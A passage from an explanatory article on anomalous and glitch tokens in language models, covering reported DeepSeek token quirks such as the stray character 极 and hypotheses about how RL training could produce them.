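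A developer could check this derivation using the output matrix from before and after RL and a count of how often the policy sampled each token, all of which a training run already produces. If the derivation holds, the rows for unsampled tokens should have moved less, and in less similar directions, than in a supervised run with the same learning rate and number of updates.

### Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek models

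DeepSeek's models have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a test that asked the models to repeat a string and write nothing else. The models treated the token *Nameeee* (with a leading space) as either an emoji or a mathematical expression. Fan and colleagues report that a later version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, repeated *Azalera* as "saysay" and gave the length of *Kapunoang* as 3.

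Users of DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, reported that it inserted the common Chinese character 极 ("extremely") into program code and ordinary text where it made no sense. This overuse is the opposite of the problem with under-trained and forgotten tokens, which appear too rarely.

DeepSeek has said little about it. The company's notes for V3.1-Terminus, a September 2025 update, list less mixing of Chinese and English and fewer abnormal characters among the improvements, but give no cause.

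The explanations came from users. One guess was that synthetic training data contained stray uses of 极, and that RL then taught the model to use it as a sort of end marker or as a signal to switch languages. RL could do something like this because it also reinforces stray tokens in correct answers. Supervised training on the same faulty data could also produce the character without RL. Comparing how often 极 appears in outputs from checkpoints before and after RL would help distinguish the two explanations.
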